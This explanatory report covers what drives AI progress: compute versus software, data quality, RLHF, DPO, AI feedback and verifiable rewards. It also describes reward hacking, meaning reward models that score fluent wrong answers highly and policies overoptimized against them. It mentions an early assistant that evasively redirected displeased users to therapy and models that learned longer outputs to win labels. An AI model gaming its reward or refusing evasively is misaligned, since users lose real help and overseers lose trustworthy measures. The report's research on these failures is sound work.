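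Llama 2 70B is an odd starting point, because OpenAI's GPT-4, released in the same period, was the leading model on the ECI. A 5,000-fold rise in compute would take more than five years at 5x a year, but the two models came out at most two and a half years apart. Much of the rise must therefore be the gap between Meta's compute and the real leader's, which makes the 80 to 90% figure a poor guide to what moved the frontier from one year to the next. The figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, but Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found compute dominant, so the direction of the result is fairly robust.

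Their results for smaller models are quite different. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of about 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold. Shared progress and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to this. A company without the largest computing budget can therefore use better software to reach earlier scores with less compute, even if it can't take the lead.

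### Changes that pay off only at scale

All these estimates treat A and C as separate quantities. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to account, one innovation at a time, for the total software gain between 2012 and 2023, which Ho's 2024 study had put at about 22,000x.

The researchers first trained small models with and without individual improvements, such as newer activation functions and better optimisers, and measured how much extra compute the older version needed to catch up. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped, so the improvements together gave only a 7.9x gain, compared with the 21.7x expected from multiplying the individual results.

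They then compared the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced from 2017 onward, at several sizes. To reach a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives an advantage of 352 times.

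The second change that mattered more at larger sizes came from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, which corrected a rule that had led developers to give large models too little training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction produced a 3.7x gain at 2023 budgets, and that everything else they counted added a factor of about 2.6x. Multiplying all three gains gives about 3,360x, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

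The measured rate of software progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a design's advantage over the LSTM doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows 5x a year. Even if nobody invents anything, software efficiency will grow about 1.6x a year measured against the LSTM, but not at all measured against an ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues get almost the same result for a series of Transformers of one improved type, with growth of 63% a year against the LSTM and none against the standard Transformer. When a gain requires both an invention and more compute, dividing the credit between algorithms and compute is partly arbitrary, and measured software progress could slow if compute growth slowed.

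The 352x figure, the largest in this account, is an extrapolation. The biggest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure extends their trend by roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. The two changes still account for most of the gain when the assumed difference in trend varies by 25% in either direction, but the trend could change at sizes nobody tested. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. It is good evidence that earlier estimates misdescribed the progress of the 2010s, but it has little bearing on why frontier progress sped up in 2024.

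### Whether "algorithmic" progress is mostly better data

If software efficiency grew 10x a year, it would have grown about a million-fold in the almost six years between the releases of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found this hard to believe, because the two models' designs aren't different enough to explain it.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, generate more with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay specialist companies large sums for further examples. Microsoft's Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic data, do unusually well for their size. This may partly explain why Microsoft appears so efficient in the study by Mertens and colleagues.

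Distillation shows how data can produce large measured gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's capability with 3% of the training compute. Distilled models look extremely efficient because the usual calculation leaves out the compute spent on the teacher. Ho and colleagues still estimated progress at 6x a year after removing distilled models, which suggests that distillation isn't behind most of the measured progress.

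That counts against distillation as the main explanation, but much less against Millidge's broader claim. A model that isn't distilled may still have been trained on filtered text, experts' answers and some synthetic data. Researchers also can't always tell which models to remove. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim with an experiment. They chose one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching recipes between the same years was equivalent to 3.7 times. On a log scale, data accounted for about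 two-thirds of the total gain.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. But multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x gives about 44x, while they measured a gain of 1.57x a year from changing both, or about 15x over six years. The gains therefore overlap considerably when converted into compute, so the exact split between them is not very reliable.

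The choice of test also affects which data looks better. The Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of web pages. Patel and Han suggest that such material doesn't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might well do better on a coding test. "Better data" partly means data that resembles the test, so some measured software progress may not carry over to other work.

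Another limitation is that results from small models may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from messier text. They also point out that many improvements to model design were valuable because they let developers train much larger models without the run failing. An experiment with small models shows little or none of that benefit.

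A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) also gives data a large role. The small open model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The author suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from engineering. These factors are guesses by someone with no experience of training language models.

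The same essay describes a problem with developers' own estimates. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them lowers the share of their computing power it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then raise the share back to 60%, staff may call that a 1.5x software gain, although the company has only recovered what it lost by expanding. Anyone who also counts the new chips in full will count part of the improvement twice. The author suspects that this inflates the estimate of about 4x a year that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2025.

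Better data probably accounts for a large part of the software progress in pre-training, and perhaps most of it at small scale. Nobody has tested this at the scale of a frontier model.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it seemed to confirm claims that scaling up pre-training had stopped producing gains. GPT-5 followed in August and scored much higher. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives an outside estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

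GPT-5 scores 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. At their average value of k, which sets how much the score rises with compute, achieving that gain through compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute. The multiple is 16 with the Llama 2 value of k and over 100 with the Llama 3.1 value. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used no more training compute than GPT-4.5, the entire gain came from A, the part of the score that compute does not explain.

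Not all of this apparent 28-fold gain over six months came from better software. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which makes GPT-5 look better by comparison. GPT-5 can also reason at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 didn't do. That reasoning takes compute every time someone uses the model, but C includes only training compute, so part of the apparent software gain comes from compute that the formula leaves out.

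The comparison also shows how much the result of Mertens and colleagues depends on where their data ends. Their data stops in March 2025, when GPT-4.5 was the top model in it, and they excluded reasoning models because they couldn't measure the extra compute. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell.

It isn't clear how much new pre-training GPT-5 involved. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. But OpenAI's European declaration for GPT-5.2 says that model isn't a modification of an earlier one, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' claim about the later releases. Either way, the reduction in training compute was temporary, since GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest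 training run so far.

### Where human data fits in

Data that people produce for training adds almost nothing to C. Suppose a company pays doctors to write 100,000 model answers of 1,000 tokens each. The answers total 100 million tokens, which is 0.001% of a training run of 10 trillion. If they make the model much better at medicine, nearly all of the improvement will count as growth in A. The same is true if the company trains on thumbs-up ratings from its users. A also includes every other improvement in software, from cleaner web text to better optimisers, and none of these studies separates the contribution of paid raters or users from the rest.

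Ho and colleagues use a single number, b, to represent everything other than compute. In Mertens and colleagues' study, the value of purchased data would appear partly as a developer's advantage and partly as an unexplained difference between its models. Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the data. Patel and Han did, but they used public datasets drawn mostly from the same collection of web pages, and they say they didn't test data from human experts.

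That omission matters because experts can demonstrate skills that are missing from the web. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage, meaning the range of skills it demonstrates. Filtering web pages raises average quality, but it can't add a step-by-step record of how an analyst builds a financial model if nobody has put one online. A company can get such records by paying analysts to make them, but a study of web data can't measure how much those records are worth.

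Human feedback enters mainly in post-training, where measurement is weakest. Ho's review lists three estimates of post-training gains. One puts the gain from individual techniques at 5x to 30x. In another, the gain from early reasoning models is equivalent to about 10 times the compute on some science and mathematics tests. The third is an informal figure of 3x a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. The first two measure particular techniques, so they don't give a yearly rate, and none of the three separates the contribution of human judgments from that of automatic checks.

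The estimates for individual developers are weak evidence about the value of user data. If users' reactions are very valuable, a company with far more users than its rivals should stand out. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, OpenAI gets about 10 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, well behind Microsoft and Nvidia at about 60 times. But the margin of error on OpenAI's figure runs from below 1x to several hundred, and the test is a multiple-choice exam, which is unlikely to measure most of what a company learns from people's reactions to a chatbot.

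## Experiments on training with paid raters' preferences

Statistical studies can't isolate what paid raters contribute, but experiments can come closer. A researcher can train the same model with and without raters' judgments, or with different numbers of judgments, and compare the results. The fullest accounts from leading developers date from 2022 and 2023. Newer studies test parts of the method, often using a model instead of raters to save money.

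### How comparisons train a model

In RLHF, raters choose between answers, and their choices train a reward model whose scores then train the language model. One prompt can produce many different answers to compare, because the language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. A common way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

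P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of three points predicts 95%, and equal scores predict 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores does not change it.

Training reduces the loss, which is −ln of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. When A scores one point higher than B, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater picks A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater picks B. A choice of B also changes the scores about 2.7 times as much. If 73 of every 100 raters choose A, the 73 smaller changes that widen the gap balance the 27 larger ones that narrow it, and the gap settles at one point.

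Once the reward model is ready, the developer uses it to train the language model on new answers that no rater has to read. The usual aim is to maximise:

average reward − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and β sets how heavily changes are penalized. Training includes this penalty because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers that raters compared, so its scores are less reliable for very different answers.

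Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and A's reward is one point higher. With β = 1, the best trade-off is to give A about 40% of the time. That share rises to 65% with β = 0.5 and almost 100% with β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the known solution to this trade-off, which gives the ideal probability of every answer for any set of rewards. They rearranged it to give the reward that a set of probabilities implies:

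r = β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + c

The constant c is the same for every answer to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so c cancels out. In the example with β = 1, A rises from 20% to 40.5% and B falls from 80% to 59.5%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.70 for A and −0.30 for B, and the gap between them is 1, the same as the original reward gap. A developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the model directly on the raters' choices.

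DPO doesn't require generating and scoring new answers during training, so each update takes less compute. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it worked at least as well as standard RLHF. Developers still need preference labels, however. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and collected new labels in each of six rounds of post-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

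### The early experiments and how fast they moved

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 hired contractors helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, so the experiment combined paid judgment with user data.

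Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That result reflects training on the example answers as well as on the comparisons. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. OpenAI could make its product much more useful with less than 2% of the original compute, without waiting for a new base model.

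*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested whether fresh feedback is more useful than old feedback. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained their assistant roughly weekly, gave the newest versions to crowdworkers, and added the resulting comparisons to the training data.

A controlled test then compared two models of 52 billion parameters. One was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the earliest assistant. The other was trained on the same number, but about two-thirds involved answers from improved versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained with the newer feedback. An early assistant rarely writes two excellent answers to the same prompt, so a reward model trained on its answers has few examples from which to learn the difference between good and very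 good.

The settings were otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that fresh comparisons help. The evidence is imperfect because the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the pool's quality improved.

Meta did the same on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. Before each round, Meta gathered new comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the answers it scores change.

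Computing was probably not the main delay. For the largest Llama 2 model, the reinforcement learning step took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. Training reward models and generating answers took additional time, but waiting for raters may well have slowed the work at least as much as computing did.

Meta's researchers also saved time in testing by using the reward model's scores to choose between candidate models and asking people to check only the major versions. They stopped collecting example answers after 27,540 because the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, and they suggested putting more of the effort into comparing answers.

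With frequent updates, though, the model could get worse at some skills. The third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier ones. It had learned only from answers by the version just before it, so Meta added the best answers from all previous versions to later rounds of training.

### How much more labels help

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. Meta's reward models were still improving after more than a million comparisons.

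Bai and colleagues found that additional labels brought diminishing returns. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, so each doubling added about the same amount. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead examined the quality of the final answers. They replaced raters with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which let them produce 300,000 comparisons cheaply. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts.

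The best achievable gain rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would improve the answers slightly less than going from 30,000 to 300,000 did, although it would take ten times as many extra comparisons. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, and slightly better in two of the tests, so the strongly diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

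This curve may not apply directly to a developer's labelling budget, for two reasons. Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. Some of the gain may have come from a wider range of topics. They also used one fixed model to write the answers. A developer that collects labels in rounds starts each round with a better model, so its returns may shrink more slowly.

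### How often raters agree

OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of raters whose choices they hadn't been trained on about 70% of the time, nearly as often as another rater would have. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, but training on their choices produced a better assistant.

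Random disagreement among raters does limited harm because much of it averages out. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the gains followed much the same curve. Collecting more labels doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, so more of their labels would only have reinforced the model's habit of inventing links.

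Labels also become less informative as models improve, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of choices when raters considered one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. At Anthropic, the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% on answers from the earliest assistant to 67% on answers from the latest ones. New comparisons are more useful because they cover better answers, but they are also harder to judge correctly.

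Clearer instructions can help raters agree. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), experts judging answers to questions about images were unanimous on correctness 61% of the time at first, and 75% after the researchers improved the instructions. Using models to help with labelling may also improve quality. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a model that labelled answers with human guidance and relevant examples matched a trusted set of human labels more often than either people or models did alone.

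Whether to pay for experts depends on what the labels are for. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares labels from experts and ordinary crowdworkers on two datasets. The two groups often disagreed about individual answers, but their labels ranked the tested models in the same order, though some models would probably have changed places if more had been included. Three AI judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

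Crowdworkers may therefore be good enough for choosing between a few models. A reward model learns from every individual label, so the choice of rater is likely to matter more in training. Disagreement between crowdworkers and experts doesn't alone establish that experts' labels would produce a better model, but in specialised subjects they very likely would.

### When the reward stops tracking quality

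Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It is possible because reward models can give bad answers high scores. Bai and colleagues found an example when they wrote two answers to a question about US presidential elections. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was fluent but wrong, claiming for instance that there are 270 electors in all (there are 538). Their reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce high-scoring answers, so it will tend to find answers like this and make them more common.

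Gao and colleagues measured how the problem grows. Repeatedly asking people to judge the outputs would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained other reward models on comparisons labelled with those scores, then optimised language models against them. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the scores from the reward models used in training kept rising.

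One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, they found:

gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of KL, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the gain is gone when d reaches 5. For reinforcement learning the formula is d × (a − b × log d), which also rises and then falls.

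More labels and larger reward models raised the peak. A stronger KL penalty did not raise it and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when an AI judge's preferences are the measure of quality.

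Both studies used a model as the judge, but Anthropic saw something similar in a real assistant. An early version, trained too much on avoiding harm and too little on being helpful, recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

Adding chips can speed up a developer only so much, because extra optimisation against the same labels eventually makes the model worse. Aouad and colleagues calculate that the amount of drift worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. To go much further, the developer has to collect new comparisons of the improved model's outputs.

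### Whether preference training adds ability

Some of the improvement from RLHF clearly comes from abilities the model already had. Bai and colleagues tested models of 13 and 52 billion parameters on standard benchmarks before and after RLHF. The models scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained only the question. When it also contained a few worked examples, they scored about the same as before, because the examples had brought out the same ability without RLHF.

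The InstructGPT results support the same conclusion. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. Best-of-n sampling is even clearer evidence, since it doesn't change the language model and every gain comes from choosing among answers the model could already write.

Training on raters' preferences could plausibly lead a model to regularly write things the original model almost never would. Meta's researchers point out that people can recognise a better answer than they could write themselves, so the raters' writing ability doesn't limit what the model can learn. Over several rounds, training could make rare answers common and then build on them. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF on ordinary conversations made models already trained on code better at programming, but they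 attributed this to the models having become better at following instructions.

A more decisive test would look for problems that a model solves after preference training but that the starting model fails in thousands of attempts. Without such a test, the evidence favours the view that preference training mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training. Bai and colleagues raised this question but didn't settle it.

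Bringing out a model's existing ability can still produce large gains on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time, if errors are independent and it can't correct them. At 98% per step, it will succeed 67% of the time. Training that only makes good steps more consistent could therefore lengthen a model's time horizon considerably, but it probably can't replace the gains from a better base model for long.

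### Why preference wins don't measure frontier progress

Public leaderboards collect the same kind of comparisons as RLHF, but from volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, users talk to two models and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). These votes are useful evidence of which model people like, but a poor measure of how fast frontier models are improving.

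A win rate describes one model relative to another. A 60% win rate over last year's model could come from a friendlier tone or from the ability to do a week's work unaided. The win rate also depends on what people ask. If both models can answer a question well, raters choose based on style, even if the models differ greatly on harder problems. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT, and the roughly 4,000 prompts in Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2 included no coding or reasoning.

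A model can win more comparisons while getting worse at something a benchmark measures. In the clearest example, raters preferred the small InstructGPT model to a model more than a hundred times its size, but it was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of its own size on a standard test. OpenAI also found that RLHF initially lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pre-training text into the RLHF training reduced these losses but didn't remove them all.

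On difficult questions, many raters can't tell whether an answer is right. They may prefer a fluent but mistaken proof to a correct one that is hard to follow, and this problem gets worse as models are used for work that fewer people can check.

The result also depends on the judge. Meta's reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT by the third RLHF version, and GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the final version more than 60% of the time. With human raters and a different set of prompts, Llama 2 won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The raters also agreed with each other less when two models were this closely matched, as frontier models usually are.

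## Experiments that replace raters with AI judgments and automatic checks

Early RLHF projects spent weeks collecting labels, while much of the training on those labels took hours. Developers have since tried two substitutes for human raters: AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers, and verifiable rewards, in which a program checks them. If these substitutes work as well as people, a shortage of raters can't slow a developer much.

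### How a model can label answers

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles in ordinary English.

The researchers started with an assistant that RLHF had already made helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers had the assistant criticise its own answer and then rewrite it. The rewrite advises against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this process several times, drawing a principle at random to guide each round, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the final versions.

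In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A model then answered a multiple-choice question about which one better followed a principle, and its choices became preference labels. The researchers mixed these with human labels about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual. People still wrote the principles and prompts and judged helpfulness.

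Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels about harm. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because these crowdworkers were told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas those who produced the older labels had rewarded evasiveness. Part of the new method's advantage may therefore come from a better goal rather than better labels.

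Constitutional AI was designed partly to make the training goal easier to change. When a company using RLHF changes its definition of good behaviour, it has to collect new human labels, often tens of thousands. If it uses a constitution instead, it can edit a sentence and have a model relabel the answers.

### AI labels against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared AI and human labels under equal conditions, which Constitutional AI had not done. The researchers took existing sets of human comparisons and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. They then trained one small model with the human labels and another with the AI labels, and asked people to judge the results. The baseline in the table is the small model before reinforcement learning.

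| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people had no significant preference between the two models' summaries or helpful replies. Correcting for length removed more than half of each model's advantage on summaries, so the models had partly learned from the labels to write longer summaries. An AI label cost an estimated $0.06 and a human one $0.67.

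The AI judge was much larger than the model in training, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) relays an argument that many of the gains from AI feedback may come from using a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues' own results partly counter this objection. When the judge was the same size as the model in training, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. This result matters at the frontier, where a developer may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

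In another experiment, the judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. This could save a developer time, because they wouldn't have to retrain a reward model as the answers change.

AI labels have since become very cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 cents per human label and about 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label for spotting hate speech in TikTok comments. That task is simpler than comparing two long answers, so these prices don't carry over directly to preference training.

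Recent evidence on the quality of machine-generated labels is mixed, and the human evaluations are small. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares 50,000 original labels with labels that a small classifier produced from a model's internal activity. People preferred the model trained on the classifier's labels under one training method, but preferred the one trained on the original labels under DPO.

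In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), AI judges compared grammar corrections. Where people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77% of the time when the AI judges were unanimous and 58% when they split. A developer can therefore improve AI labels by discarding split votes, though this also discards many of the harder comparisons.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) gives a clearer case for human data. It tests whether AI judges can predict where people prefer advertisements to appear in a chatbot's replies. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, was the worst judge at first, but after training on human comparisons it did significantly better than frontier models that had only received instructions. Even very capable models may not predict people's preferences about a new kind of product well without data collected from people.

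### Training on answers that a program can check

A verifiable reward doesn't depend on anybody's taste. The best-documented example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning.

At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked each answer and gave 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. (A second part of the reward, with the same weight, was for putting the reasoning in the right place. The examples below assume that every answer earned it.) DeepSeek then calculated how much better each answer was than the others to the same question:

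advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare correct answer much more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

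<br>

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had shown it how to check its work. The model also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after its base model's training data ended, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the result.

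The run took a little over eight days (about 198 hours) on 512 chips. Anthropic's researchers needed about five weeks of comparisons from crowdworkers for their 2022 experiment with weekly retraining.

### Where DeepSeek-R1 still used human judgment

R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and the model wrote poorly. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages. The table shows scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a model general requests and measures how often an AI judge prefers its answers.

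| Model and latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models (R1) | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

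In the first stage, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a model imitated their rewrites to produce more, and people checked the results.

In the third stage, about 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems for which DeepSeek kept only answers judged correct. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and some reused material from an earlier model. Annotators checked the reasoning that a model had added to some of these 200,000 examples.

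The last stage used AI feedback for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Some of the prompts came from users who had agreed to share them. A second reward model was trained on 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe.

All this added only two points to R1-Zero's AIME score but more than tripled its AlpacaEval score. That gain may be inflated, because one AI judge helped train the model and another graded it. But R1 also did well with human voters, sharing first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking a week after its release.

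R1-Zero's reasoning training needed no human judgments of its answers, but it depended on earlier human work. The questions, many of them from exams and programming contests, came with answers or tests. The base model's pre-training had already included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages used in pre-training, so the base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's post-training.

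### Environments and rubrics

A question with a known answer is the simplest case. An RL environment extends this method to work that takes many steps. It consists of a task, a set of tools, a grader and a starting situation, such as a folder of code. The model reads files, makes changes and runs programs until it stops. The grader then scores the final state, and the system restores the original folder for the next attempt.

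Each of DeepSeek's 8,000 bug-fixing problems has most of these parts: a real bug report, the faulty code and a set of tests that fail until the model fixes the code.

Much work has no test to run. For this, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular task, and have a model decide whether an answer meets each one. A simple way to calculate the reward is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

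For the user who wanted to draw every day but had only ten minutes on the train, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to fitting into ten minutes, 2 to needing only a pencil and small notebook, and 1 to suggesting a first exercise. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, whether the answer is correct.

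Rubrics can also help where a correct answer exists. A check of the final answer gives full marks to a model whose errors cancelled out, but a rubric can penalise the bad steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining automatic checks and rubrics did better than using either alone.

### From judging answers to writing tasks

These methods change what people are paid to do. With an automatic check, someone supplies each question and its answer once and doesn't have to grade the model's attempts. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million answers (16 per question × 32 questions per step × 10,400 steps). It went through its questions 1.6 times, so each question produced about 26 scored attempts. Grading them all by hand at one minute each would take about 89,000 hours, or 44 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

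The saving can be large for harder work too. Assume that:

- an expert takes eight hours to write a task and a reliable grader;
- the model makes 16 attempts at it on each of five passes through the training set;
- an expert would take half an hour to grade one attempt by hand.

Eight hours of writing then gives 80 graded attempts, compared with 16 from eight hours of grading. If the developer reuses the task for two later models, the total rises to 240. Running the attempts still costs money, and a bad grader could waste all of it.

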